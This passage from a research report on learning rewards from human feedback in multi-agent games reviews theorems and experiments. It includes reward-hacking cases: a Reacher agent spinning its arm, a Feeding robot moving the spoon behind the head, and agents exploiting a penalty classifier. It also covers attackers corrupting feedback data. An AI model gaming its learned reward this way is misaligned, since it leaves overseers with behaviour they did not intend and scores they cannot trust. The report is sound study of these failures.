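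This sort of pessimism backfires in a game, because recognising an equilibrium requires knowing what each player would get by deviating from it. If the learner assumes the worst about every deviation it hasn't seen, any familiar way of playing looks stable.

Zhang and colleagues use two small zero-sum games, shown here with rescaled payoffs, to prove that single-policy coverage is insufficient. The row player chooses U or D, and the column player chooses L or R. Each number is what the row player wins and the column player loses.

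| Choices | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U, L | 0 | 0 |
| U, R | 1 | −1 |
| D, L | −1 | 1 |
| D, R | 0 | 0 |

The equilibrium of game 1 is (U, L), because the row player's payoff drops from 0 to −1 if they switch to D, and so does the column player's if they switch to R. In game 2 both switches are profitable, and the equilibrium is (D, R).

Suppose the recordings show only (U, L) and (D, R), which cover the equilibrium of both games. Both outcomes have a payoff of 0 in both games, so raters split evenly between them in either game, and no number of comparisons can reveal which game the players are in.

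Because of this ignorance, any strategies the learner recommends have a Nash gap of at least 1 in one of the two games, and 1 is the most a player can win in a round. Suppose the learner tells the row player to choose U with probability p and the column player to choose L with probability q. The row player's average payoff is p − q in game 1 and q − p in game 2, so the Nash gap is 2 − p − q in game 1 and p + q in game 2. The two gaps always add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more.

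Having raters judge a deviation solves the problem. If they compare (U, L) with (D, L) from the row player's side, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that about 73% of them prefer (U, L) in game 1 and only 27% in game 2.

A collection of expert games can have the same gap. Strong players seldom make the moves that strong opponents punish, so the games contain few of those moves and even fewer of the punishments. A learner trained on these games may therefore have no evidence that a premature attack would fail.

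### What lone deviations buy

Zhang and colleagues also prove that unilateral coverage is sufficient. For every candidate set of strategies, their algorithm computes an optimistic estimate of each player's return from the best reply and a pessimistic estimate of that player's current return. It adds up the differences across players and picks the candidate with the smallest total. Because the data cover every deviation from the equilibrium by a single player, the optimistic estimates for the equilibrium cannot be much too high. The equilibrium therefore gets a small total, and the algorithm picks a candidate that is at least as stable. The proof assumes that rewards and transitions are linear in known features and that raters answer as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts.

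Unilateral coverage can require far less data than uniform coverage. With four players and ten strategies each, there are 10,000 combinations of strategies. If the equilibrium uses one fixed strategy per player, only 37 of these matter for unilateral coverage: the equilibrium itself and the 36 combinations in which one player switches to one of nine alternatives.

But the feedback can't cover less when the equilibrium mixes all the strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who deviates to rock can meet rock, paper or scissors, so the judged play has to include every pairing. A strategy game in which several good strategies counter each other is more like rock-paper-scissors than like the two small games above. Coverage is therefore hardest to reduce in the games where it matters most for this report's question.

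Another practical difficulty is that whoever collects the recordings needs to know roughly where the equilibrium is before anyone has learned it. Interactive feedback could help if the agent trains against opponents that look for its weaknesses and raters see the results. The theorem also guarantees only one equilibrium. Games with more than two players, such as Diplomacy, can have many, and strategies from different equilibria may work badly together.

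### Experiments with and without deviations

The algorithm behind the theorem is too slow to use, so Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments with a simpler one. It trains a reward model on the comparisons and an imitation model on the recorded actions, then trains a team of agents using both. No people took part in the experiments, and a program generated the comparisons from the agents' true scores, with random errors that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

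Three of the tasks were particle environments, which are simple two-dimensional worlds with a few moving agents. In Spread, the agents must occupy different landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents must reach a target that only its partner knows, so they have to communicate. In Tag, three agents chase a faster one. The fourth task was Overcooked, a kitchen game in which two cooks gather ingredients, cook them and serve the dishes.

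The recordings came from four kinds of team: fully trained experts, half-trained rookies, agents acting at random, and experts with one rookie among them, which supplied the examples of a single agent deviating. Each particle environment dataset had 38,400 recordings, and each Overcooked dataset had 960. Higher scores are better.

| Dataset | Recordings | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
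| Diversified | Equal parts expert, lone deviation, rookie and random | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | Half expert, a quarter lone deviation, a quarter random | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | Three quarters expert, a quarter random | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 |
| Pure-Expert | All expert | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 |

Comparing Mix-Unilateral with Mix-Expert shows the effect of lone deviations. Replacing a third of the expert play with deviations raised the score from 35 to 222 in Overcooked, but made no real difference in Spread and Reference. In Tag, Zhang and colleagues found that the proportion of expert play mattered more than variety, which they attribute to the precise movements the task requires.

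Adding random play to expert play also helped in Reference, raising the score from about −29 to −19. This is probably because random play makes the recordings differ more in quality, and has little to do with equilibria. When every recording shows an expert team, the comparisons are between play of nearly equal quality, so the reward model learns very little from them. The reward model trained on expert play alone gave almost uninformative predictions.

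The Overcooked result also held for another learning algorithm, adapted from batch-constrained Q-learning, which scored 215 with deviations and 50 without. It did not hold for an adaptation of implicit Q-learning, which scored 17 on the Diversified dataset and 0 on all the others. So the deviations were useful, but the choice of algorithm mattered at least as much.

I would not read these experiments as a direct test of the theorem, and the reasons are fairly simple.

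The agents in Spread, Reference and Overcooked all cooperate. The only opponent is the fleeing agent in Tag, whose fixed policy could not adapt. The scores measure how well a team does together, whereas the theorem is about how much a player could gain by deviating. Data from a rookie playing among experts covers only a few of the possible deviations. Although the tasks are small, the method performed poorly with larger teams. In Spread with seven agents, the trained teams scored −25.5 per agent with deviations in the data and −26.3 with expert play only, both worse than the −23.6 scored by agents moving at random.

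### Smoothing the reward and staying near the data

Zhang and colleagues added two techniques to make the training work. One smooths the reward over time by penalising large jumps in predicted reward from one step to the next. Without this penalty, a reward model can fit the data just as well by putting the entire reward on the last step, because a comparison of two whole recordings depends only on their total rewards. The agents then get little guidance along the way. Expert teams also often open with a fixed routine, such as a particular signal, and a reward model can learn to recognise the routine instead of the good play that follows.

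The other technique reduces agents' reward for actions that the imitation model estimates were unlikely in the recordings. This is a practical form of the pessimism described above.

On the Diversified dataset, smoothing raised the score from −22.2 to −20.8 in Spread and from −21.9 to −18.9 in Reference. It did not help in Tag or Overcooked. The penalty mattered much more. Adding a strong penalty raised the score from 0 to about 240 in Overcooked and from about 4 to about 29 in Tag.

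Copying the recordings cannot fully explain these scores, since the Pure-Expert dataset offered the best behaviour to copy and gave the worst result in Overcooked. But the dependence on the penalty is a problem if feedback is meant to lead agents to new strategies, because an agent that loses reward for unfamiliar actions will rarely find a winning strategy that is missing from the recordings.

Overcooked is another example of how little you can learn about a policy from its reward model's accuracy. Measured step by step, the reward model trained only on expert play had the smallest error of the four (1.72, where unrelated numbers would give about 2), yet its agents scored almost nothing. The Diversified model had an error of 2.04, and its agents did best. Zhang and colleagues point out that rewarding agents for cooking a dish gives nearly the same total as rewarding them for serving it,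 although the rewards arrive at different steps.

### When some of the feedback is wrong

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extended the theory to data that an attacker has tampered with. The attacker sees the whole dataset and can change both the recordings and the judgements in a share ε of it in any way, so the results also apply when a small share of the raters are careless.

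The bound on the Nash gap caused by corruption grows almost in proportion to ε under uniform coverage, but with the square root of ε under unilateral coverage. Ignoring other factors, 1% corruption contributes 0.01 under uniform coverage and 0.1 under unilateral coverage, where halving the contribution requires cutting corruption to a quarter. Data that are just sufficient when everyone answers honestly therefore give a weaker guarantee when some answers are corrupted. Nika and colleagues say it is an open question whether a better algorithm could improve on the square root.

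The other factors matter in long games. The full bound for uniform coverage includes a term that grows exponentially with the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing useful for a strategy game with hundreds of steps. The bound for unilateral coverage grows more slowly, with the number of steps to the power 2.5.

Both algorithms must also search through every joint policy, which is infeasible in games of any size. Nika and colleagues therefore give a faster algorithm whose target is a coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker form of stability than a Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the players may coordinate through a shared random signal, and no player gains by deciding, before seeing the signal, to ignore it and play something else. The bound still grows with the square root of ε. The paper is purely theoretical, and Nika and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

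### Preferences that run in a circle

All of these results assume that each player's preferences come from a reward, but some preferences cannot. For example, if raters prefer rush to build, build to defence, and defence to rush, no reward model that gives each strategy one score can represent their preferences, because rush would have to score higher than itself.

Such a circle can arise even if every rater is perfectly consistent. Imagine three equal groups of raters:

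- one ranks rush first, then build, then defence
- one ranks build first, then defence, then rush
- one ranks defence first, then rush, then build

Two thirds of the raters prefer rush to build, two thirds prefer build to defence, and two thirds prefer defence to rush, so the majority preferences are circular. Individuals can have circular preferences too. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites experiments from 1969 in which the psychologist Amos Tversky found such preferences.

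A reward model trained on circular preferences still produces scores, and they can be quite misleading. Say that 90% of raters prefer rush to build, 60% prefer build to defence, and 70% prefer defence to rush, with equally many comparisons of each pair. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives rush the highest score:

| Strategy | Reward model's score | Share in the unbeaten mix |
|---|---|---|
| Rush | 0.69 | 1/7 |
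| Defence | 0.55 | 4/7 |
| Build | 0 | 2/7 |

The fitted model predicts that 53% of raters prefer rush to defence, but the true figure is 30%. An agent that maximises the model's reward always rushes, although most raters prefer defence.

The last column of the table shows a different answer, a mix of the three strategies. An agent that uses this mix wins exactly half of its comparisons against each of rush, build and defence, so raters do not prefer any alternative to it on average. Wang and colleagues call such a policy a von Neumann winner, and others call it a minimax winner. One always exists if policies can be random, and it is an equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete for the raters' approval. Rush has the largest winning margin of the three strategies but the smallest share of the mix, because a little of it is enough to counter build.

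### Self-play preference optimisation and Nash learning

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a way to find this mix without a reward model. They call it self-play preference optimisation:

1. The agent produces several trajectories with its current policy.
2. A rater, or a program standing in for one, compares them with each other.
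3. Each trajectory's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, and the process repeats.

The reward for a strategy now depends on what else the agent does. In the example above, if the agent mostly rushes, defending wins 70% of its comparisons, so the agent shifts towards defence. Once it mostly defends, building earns more reward, and the cycle continues. Swamy and colleagues prove that the average of the agent's policies over training approaches the minimax winner. A single agent is enough because the game is symmetric, meaning the chance that a rater prefers A to B is one minus the chance that they prefer B to A.

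The method was tested on a choice between three options, using simulated groups of raters whose combined preferences were circular. It found the right mix almost exactly for various group sizes, while agents trained with a reward model ended up choosing a single option. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot moved around a plane, and the simulated rater always preferred a position slightly further round the circle. Over the course of training, the robot's final position moved round in full circles. On average this matched the even spread the theory predicts, but at any one point in training the robot tended towards a particular direction. A developer who keeps only the last version of an agent like this may get one strategy instead of the mix.

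When preferences are not circular, the method can handle noisy answers less well than a reward model, which averages out the noise. It did noticeably worse in some environments when Swamy and colleagues flipped some of the simulated answers at random. The method also requires fresh comparisons throughout training, but so did their reward models, which performed consistently worse when the researchers froze them partway through.

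Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies the same idea to language models. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe the game it tries to solve. Two policies compete for preference, and each pays a penalty for straying from a reference policy. The equilibrium policy π* satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/β)

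where y is a response, π_ref is the reference policy, w(y) is the chance that y wins a comparison against π*, and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, raising a response's win rate from 40% to 60% makes it about seven times as likely. But a response that the reference policy never gives has π_ref(y) = 0, and it stays at zero however good it is. As with the Overcooked agents, the penalty keeps training stable by ruling out strategies that are absent at the start.

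Horwitz and colleagues object that these methods use only the average win rate, which hides divided opinions just as a single reward does. The average is also the same for a strategy that wins half of its comparisons on every map and one that wins all of them on half the maps and none on the rest. Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes, and report better safety in language models with no significant loss in win rate.

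### A circle among raters and a circle on the map

Strategies can beat each other in a circle without raters' preferences being circular. In rock-paper-scissors, each option beats one other and loses to the third, but everyone agrees that winning is better than losing, so a score of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss captures the preference. The same is true of a war game where rush beats build, build beats defence and defence beats rush. A reward model given the whole game, including the opponent's moves, can give a high score to a rush that beat a build and a low score to a rush that lost to a defence. These scores don't contradict each other, though the agent still has to find a good mix of strategies by playing against varied opponents.

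The reverse can also happen. The four-legged robot had no opponent at all, and its circle existed only in the simulated rater's preferences.

Methods that look for an unbeaten mix of strategies address circular preferences among raters. In Wang and colleagues' setup, each of the two players acts in its own copy of the environment and cannot affect the other's, and a rater then compares their trajectories. An opponent in the war game would be part of the environment in both copies. If every rater prefers watching a rush, the von Neumann winner rushes every time, and an opponent who defends will beat it every time. Being unbeaten in comparisons therefore protects an agent from opponents only to the extent that raters prefer strategies that beat those opponents.

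When strategies beat each other in a cycle, raters' preferences can form a cycle too. Someone who sees two short clips, one of a rush and one of a build, may imagine the two armies fighting each other and choose the rush. By the same reasoning, they would choose build over defence and defence over rush. Showing raters two complete games against the same opponent would remove this source of contradiction. The resulting reward would then measure play against that opponent, so the recordings would also need to include other opponents.

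## Experiments with simulated feedback: new levels, new agents and misleading cues

The theorems show how a learned reward can fail on a new map, but not how often this happens in practice. To find out, researchers have to compare the learned reward with the true one, so most experiments use tasks that already have a score. A program uses the score to answer the comparisons in place of a person. The learning algorithm receives only the answers, and the researchers use the score afterwards to measure how well the agent did.

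Simulated feedback also saves human time. One of the experiments below used 52,326 comparisons. A single person would need 44 to 73 hours to make that many at the pace Christiano and colleagues reported, three to five seconds each. Researchers can also choose how often, if ever, a simulated rater makes mistakes.

A simulated rater is unrealistically good in some ways, since it never misjudges a camera angle or marks down a strategy for being unfamiliar, but it is worse than a person in others. Most simulated raters add up the reward earned within a clip, which works when a task gives a reward at nearly every step. In a strategy game that rewards only the final win, two clips from the middle of a game both score zero, so the rater would rate them equal even if any experienced player could see who was ahead.

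### New levels: ranked demonstrations in Procgen

Many early experiments used Atari games, which repeat the same levels in the same order, so an agent can do well by memorising them. The Procgen benchmark has 16 games that generate new levels. In *Assessing Generalization in Reward Learning*, Makiievskyi, Zhou and Chiswick asked whether a reward model trained on some Procgen levels would also work on others. They did this work at the 2020 AI Safety Camp, a programme for early-career researchers.

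The experiments used T-REX, an algorithm that learns from recorded games ranked from worse to better. It cuts the recordings into short clips and treats a clip from a better game as better than a clip from a worse one. This produces many comparisons from a few recordings, but some are wrong because good games contain poor moments.

The project covered four games. In CoinRun the player dodges enemies to reach a coin at the end of the level, and in FruitBot the player eats fruit and avoids other food. StarPilot is a side-scrolling shooter, and in BigFish a small fish grows by eating others. For each game, the team trained agents on the true score and saved copies at various stages of training. They then recorded 2,000 demonstrations, each on a different level and played by a randomly chosen copy, so that the skill of play varied. They set aside 500 demonstrations for testing and trained reward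 models on between 9 and 1,000 of the rest, whereas the original T-REX experiments had needed only 12. They did five runs with each number of demonstrations.

The reward models were reasonably accurate at identifying which of two clips came from the better game. But the correlation between their predictions and the true reward was erratic and sometimes strongly negative, and the few agents that the team trained on them played very badly. In plots, the predicted reward was negative at the start of a game and rose as the game went on, so the models seemed to have learned little more than to give later moments a higher reward. Makiievskyi and colleagues suspected that the models were using the background images to detect how far a game had progressed. They also doubted that T-REX had learned much more than survival in its original tasks, where lasting longer usually goes with a higher score.

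To find the fault, the team gave the algorithm the true reward of each clip instead of the ranking of the whole game. Predictions improved a lot in several games, but in FruitBot the predicted reward rose when the agent ate fruit and still didn't fall when it ate something harmful. Trained agents rarely eat the wrong food, so the recordings might have contained too few examples of this. Makiievskyi and colleagues doubted this explanation, because they had included poor players on purpose and adding more of them didn't help.

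I would treat these results as suggestive. The write-up is unfinished and has notes in place of several plots. It gives no numbers for the accuracy, the correlations or the agents' scores. The team also could not rule out a programming error.

### New agents: the retraining test

The feedback in the Procgen project came from a fixed set of recordings. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) studied interactive feedback in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. They then ran the retraining test, in which a new agent learns from the frozen reward model, and measured that agent's true score.

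McKinney and colleagues mainly used HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated two-legged robot earns reward for running forward and loses a little for effort. A program compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips over 50 rounds. The researchers varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. At each setting, they trained ten reward models, then trained five new agents on each.

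With more training, the original agent ran better and the new agents ran worse, so training that improves the original agent can make the reward model worse. The likely reason is the range of clips compared. An agent that trains for longer between rounds soon produces almost only good running, so the program mostly compares good clips with other good clips. In the run with 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range from bad to good. A new agent starts out flailing, and a reward model trained on few clips of the transition from flailing to running can't guide it well. The expert-only recordings in Overcooked had a similar weakness.

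In a second experiment, the feedback covered little of one part of the environment. The environment was a 20 × 20 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the program judged few clips of the outside room. Across 20 runs, each with a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original ones, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The networks had given some places in the outside room a very high reward for no reason, and some of the new agents went there.

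When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original. Networks trained on different samples of the data tend to make different errors where they have no data, so the false peaks partly cancel. If the errors were independent, averaging five networks would shrink the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of its size for a single network. Averaging barely affected the original agents, so a researcher who looked only at them would have seen no reason to average.

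The failures do not always occur. In a simpler 10 × 10 grid, training the original agent for longer did not noticeably harm the new ones. McKinney and colleagues warn that the remedies that worked in these small tasks may not work in larger ones. The Atari retraining tests show that similar failures occur in more complex games, though possibly for other reasons.

### Misleading cues: accurate reward models and bad policies

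Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave the reward model far more data. They recorded 324 trajectories of an expert agent, varying the share of random actions from none to all. A program then compared every possible pair without error, producing 52,326 comparisons.

The experiments used three main tasks. In Reacher, a simple arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each reward model was tested on 1,770 new comparisons and then used to train an agent.

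| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranked the bad policy above the good one, so the agents had not simply failed to learn. In Feeding, the agent trained on the learned reward got a return of 277 under that reward, while the successful agent got 124.

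The Feeding robot tended to move the spoon past the person's mouth and behind their head. Let d be the distance from mouth to spoon, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Leaving aside the food and other terms, the true reward is −|d|, which is highest at the mouth. In nearly all the recordings the spoon was in front of the face, where −|d| equals d, and the reward model learned something close to d.

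| Position of the spoon | True reward, −\|d\| | Learned reward, d |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm in front of the mouth | −10 | −10 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind the mouth | −10 | +10 |

Comparing two positions in front of the face cannot distinguish between these rewards. The new comparisons came from the same expert agent, so they also rarely showed the spoon behind the head.

In Reacher the spurious cue was speed. Fast-moving arms had scored slightly better in the recordings, so the reward model gave a small bonus for speed, and the trained agent folded up its arm and spun as fast as it could. More data didn't reliably help. The agent's true return fell from −13 with 780 comparisons to −43 with 52,326, although the reward model's accuracy rose from 94% to 97%. In Feeding, however, more data raised the success rate from 6% to 60%.

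Tien and colleagues then changed one condition at a time. Removing inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint angles and speeds, greatly improved results in Reacher. It didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading cue was the distance to the mouth, an input the reward model needs.

Noisy answers made the agents much worse, although accuracy on new comparisons stayed high. The simulated rater answered fewer than 3% of the comparisons wrongly when it followed the Bradley-Terry formula instead of always choosing the better clip. The theorem in which such mistakes are informative assumes unlimited data.

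Hiding relevant information was worse still. When the reward model's input in Feeding left out what happened to the food, the success rate fell from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. An agent trained on the true score with the same limited input still succeeded 99% of the time, so the input contained enough information to do the task, even though the reward model could not learn the right reward from it. A strategy game that hides the opponent's army could produce the same gap.

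Itch Scratching was difficult because a scratch succeeds only if the tool touches the right spot, moves far enough from where it last touched, and does not press too hard. The reward model received all the measurements it needed, but it did not learn this combination even with more data or a larger network. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had taken place. In a strategy game, whether an early attack is good may also depend on a combination of factors, such as the map, the timing and the opponent's defences.

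### Why optimisation finds the errors

The failures in HalfCheetah, the two-room grid and the robot tasks have the same basic cause. The judgements cover only part of what an agent could do, and the reward model gives some of the remaining behaviour too much reward. Reinforcement learning maximises the predicted reward, so it tends to find the behaviour that the model overrates most. New comparisons from the same source can't reveal this error because they show the same kinds of behaviour as the old ones.

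Tien and colleagues measured this with EPIC, a distance between reward functions that ignores differences in scale and potential-based shaping. A larger reward network was slightly closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the kind of behaviour that the program had judged (0.21 against 0.23), but further from it on the behaviour that agents produced after training (0.71 against 0.60).

But a wrong rule doesn't always lead to a bad policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward model in a small grid where the agent had to reach a green block, placed at random in the top left or bottom right corner. They trained the model on the true rewards, which are more informative than comparisons. It learned to give 1 when no block was visible and 0 when one was, instead of the intended rule of rewarding the agent for covering the block.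 The two rules agree in this grid because the agent hides the block when it stands on it.

Michaud and colleagues confirmed this by editing the images. The model predicted a reward close to 1 when they removed the block, and a large negative reward when they added many blocks.

They then put a block in both corners at once, which gave the agent two ways to win. The predicted reward was now about 0 for reaching a block and slightly negative everywhere else, instead of the correct 1 and 0. An agent trained on these predictions still did almost exactly as well as one trained on the true reward. The learned rule was wrong, but it happened to rank the outcomes correctly, because standing on one block leaves one visible instead of two. The rule would fail in a grid with an object that deletes the blocks, because the agent would use that object.

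Their Atari experiment had a similar result. A reward model for the submarine game Seaquest relied mainly on the score display. Without the display, its predictions became much noisier, and an agent trained on them scored 540 instead of 712. But an agent trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, scoring 934 instead of 1,746, so the learned reward was affected less than the noise would suggest. Finding that a reward model uses a spurious cue is therefore a good reason to test it on levels without the cue, but isn't enough to predict how badly an agent will play there.

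### Asking about behaviour the agent has not tried

If the trouble comes from behaviour that nobody has judged, an obvious remedy is to show raters more of it. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, describe a method called ReQueST that does this without the agent having to act. It uses a model that predicts how the environment responds to actions, and builds imaginary trajectories of four types:

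- those on which several reward models disagree most
- those with the highest predicted reward, which expose overrated behaviour
- those with the lowest predicted reward, which may show dangers
- those least like anything in the data so far

A rater gives a reward to each step, and the reward model learns from these labels. The agent starts acting only after the rater is satisfied with the reward model.

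The clearest test was a navigation task on a flat square with a goal region and a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training and in the upper right corner, close to the trap, during the test. Agents that collect their own data from the first corner soon find the goal and never learn about the trap. With enough simulated feedback, ReQueST reached the goal from the new corner in roughly 60% to 80% of attempts, and its crash rate fell from about 90% to almost zero. The baseline methods kept crashing in about 70% to 90% of attempts. In a car-racing game with image inputs, ReQueST scored nearly 1,700, while the baselines stayed below 1,000.

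In the toy war game, ReQueST could show raters builds and blends even if the agent only ever rushed. But it would need a model that predicts how a whole game unfolds, including the opponent's responses. Leike and Reddy say such models are hard to get even for visually complex environments, and they list tasks with other agents as future work.

Tien and colleagues tried two simpler remedies, and both failed. One was to penalise the agent for straying from the judged behaviour. They trained a classifier to tell judged behaviour from an agent's, froze it, and reduced the agent's reward when the classifier flagged its actions. The penalty didn't help at any of the four strengths they tried, and the agent learned to exploit the classifier as well. A penalty for unlikely actions had been decisive in Overcooked, so the details of such penalties evidently matter.

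The other was interactive feedback. In 50 rounds, Tien and colleagues recorded ten new trajectories from the latest agent, had the program compare them with each other and with the old ones, and updated both the reward model and the agent. The reward model's test error stayed very low, but the agent still performed poorly. They call this experiment preliminary, and it doesn't cancel the successes of Christiano and colleagues. But it shows that new feedback on an agent's latest behaviour can leave the underlying error in place.

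### Keeping several different policies

ReQueST imagines varied behaviour. A different approach is to train several agents and reward them for behaving differently. Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, used three agents that share one reward model:

1. One agent, the anchor, simply maximises the learned reward.
2. A separate network, the discriminator, learns to guess from a state which agent is in it.
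3. The other two agents maximise the learned reward plus a bonus for being easy to identify. An agent gets the bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's.
4. A rater compares clips from across the group, and the reward model learns from the answers.

For agent i in state s, the full reward is

r(s, a) + λ log q(i|s)

where r is the learned reward, q(i|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to agent i, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. If the three agents behave identically, the discriminator can only guess, so q is 1/3 and log q is about −1.1. If an agent's behaviour identifies it with 90% probability, log q is about −0.1. With λ at 0.5, the value used for navigation, being distinctive is therefore worth about half a point per step.

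In one navigation example, PB2 and the single-agent method QPA started from the same four comparisons, which misleadingly favoured the upper left of the map. After 20 comparisons, the QPA agent was still stuck there, while one of the PB2 agents had found the region with the highest reward. The average scores over five runs, where higher is better, are less clear-cut.

| Task | Comparisons | PB2 | QPA | Best other method |
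|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 | −406 | −321 |
| 2D navigation | 10 | −127 | −112 | −116 |
| PointMaze | 8 | 19 | 31 | 36 |
| PointMaze | 20 | 146 | 111 | 107 |

The scores varied widely between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. In the navigation task, PB2 was clearly ahead with four comparisons, but its advantage disappeared with more feedback. It had the best average score in the maze with 12 or more comparisons.

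Driss and colleagues also tested simulated robots with a rater who answers at random when two clips are nearly equal. With a threshold of 10%, clips worth 95 and 100 would get a random answer. At that threshold, PB2 scored about 750 on a walking task and QPA scored about 400. With a perfect rater, the two methods did about equally well. PB2 probably did better with the imperfect rater because varied agents produce clips that are easier to tell apart, which should also help human raters.

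Giving each agent its own reward network, without the bonus, worked no better than QPA, because the networks soon became too similar to produce different behaviour. Averaging networks removed false peaks in the two-room grid, but disagreement between networks doesn't seem enough to make agents try different things.

PB2 might still lose a second winning strategy. The 90% threshold depends on the learned reward, so a strategy that the reward model underrates gets no bonus. In the toy war game, an agent that tried building would fall far below the threshold. After each round of feedback, PB2 also copies the anchor's networks into the other agents, which then have to develop their own ways of playing again. PB2 explores well around the best-known strategy, but it isn't designed to preserve strategies that look worse.

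### Several kinds of feedback

Comparisons may also be the wrong question to ask. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments: six robot movement tasks, one task with a robot arm and three driving tasks. The feedback consisted of:

- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two clips
- demonstrations by an expert agent
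- corrections, where the expert plays on from the same state and does better
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons of two such groups

Each reward model learned from about 10,000 pieces of feedback. Descriptions and comparisons of groups generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best in a swimming task. In HalfCheetah, descriptions were also more robust to noise than ratings or comparisons.

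The simulation probably overstates how well descriptions would work with human raters. The program calculates the average reward of a group of states directly from the true score, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that such feedback would be difficult to collect from people. In a strategy game, a rater would have to say how good it generally is to own a granary, which depends on the rest of the plan.

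Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. In HalfCheetah, the combination matched the best single type of feedback. In Walker2d, another walking robot, it was no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Weighting each model by its confidence did not solve the problem. Combining different kinds of feedback can correct some errors, but an average also includes the errors of the worst model.

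How well a learned reward correlated with the true one was only weakly linked to how well the agent performed. In a humanoid robot task, agents came close to expert performance even though the correlation was low, while in a four-legged robot task they fell short despite a high correlation.

### Raters who contradict each other

In the experiments described so far, the simulated raters shared one goal. Páez Franco (2024), in *The Human Factor*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined conflicting feedback in three simple control tasks: balancing a pendulum, landing a spacecraft and making a two-legged robot walk. The program reversed each preference with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0% to 100% across experiments. The study was small, with three runs per condition.

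A reversal rate of 25% significantly worsened the results in every case except the pendulum task when the algorithm asked about the pairs on which its reward models disagreed most. In the landing task, this way of choosing questions scored better than random choice when there was no conflict (−989 versus −2,210), but worse with heavy conflict (about −30,000 versus about −18,000), possibly because contradictory answers make the models disagree, which leads the algorithm to ask more questions that don't resolve the disagreement.

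Páez Franco reversed answers at random, which tests sensitivity to noise more than the effect of real disagreement about strategy. If 95% of raters would prefer one clip, reversing a quarter of the answers leaves 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 72.5% in favour of it. This weakens the signal without changing which clip most answers favour. If a minority of raters always preferred building, their answers would follow a pattern that a suitable model could learn.

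### How far the tasks had several winning strategies

Few of these experiments came close to a game with several winning strategies, and none deliberately kept one out of the training data.

| Experiment | What changed after training | More than one way to win? | Strategy held out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen games | The levels | Not by design, since the recordings varied in skill | No |
| Retraining in HalfCheetah and grids | The agent | Not by design | No |
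| Reacher, Feeding and Itch Scratching | The behaviour, as the agent trained | One intended behaviour per task | No |
| Grid with two blocks | A second block appeared | Yes, two equally good goals | No, each had appeared alone |
| ReQueST navigation | The starting corner | One goal | No |
| PB2 navigation and robots | Nothing | Different routes, but one best region in the navigation example | No |
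| Six kinds of feedback | Nothing | Not by design | No |
| Conflicting raters | Nothing | Not by design | No |

These studies are also better at detecting one kind of error than another because of how they measure success. If a reward model overrates a bad behaviour, the agent adopts it and its true score drops. But the agent can miss a good strategy that the reward model underrates because nobody has judged it, and its score won't drop as long as it still wins with the strategy it knows. This second error shows up in the score only when the familiar strategy stops working, as the rush does on the map with little iron.

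## Studies in which people compare recorded behaviour

A simulated rater judges a clip by the score the agent earned in it. A person may also consider what the behaviour seems likely to lead to, which can improve or worsen the agent's training. The clearest evidence comes from experiments with simulated robots and Atari games, in which researchers trained some agents on human comparisons and others on simulated ones, then measured how well the agents did on the true score.

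### Robots and Atari games without a visible score

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm did most of the judging. The researchers gave them a short description of each task and asked them to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The researchers also blacked out the score display and hid the ends of games from the agent, because a sudden ending hints that something went wrong.

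On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Human comparisons were usually slightly less effective than simulated ones, and at worst about half as efficient. However, they were more effective for a four-legged robot called Ant. The instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, which helped it learn to walk.

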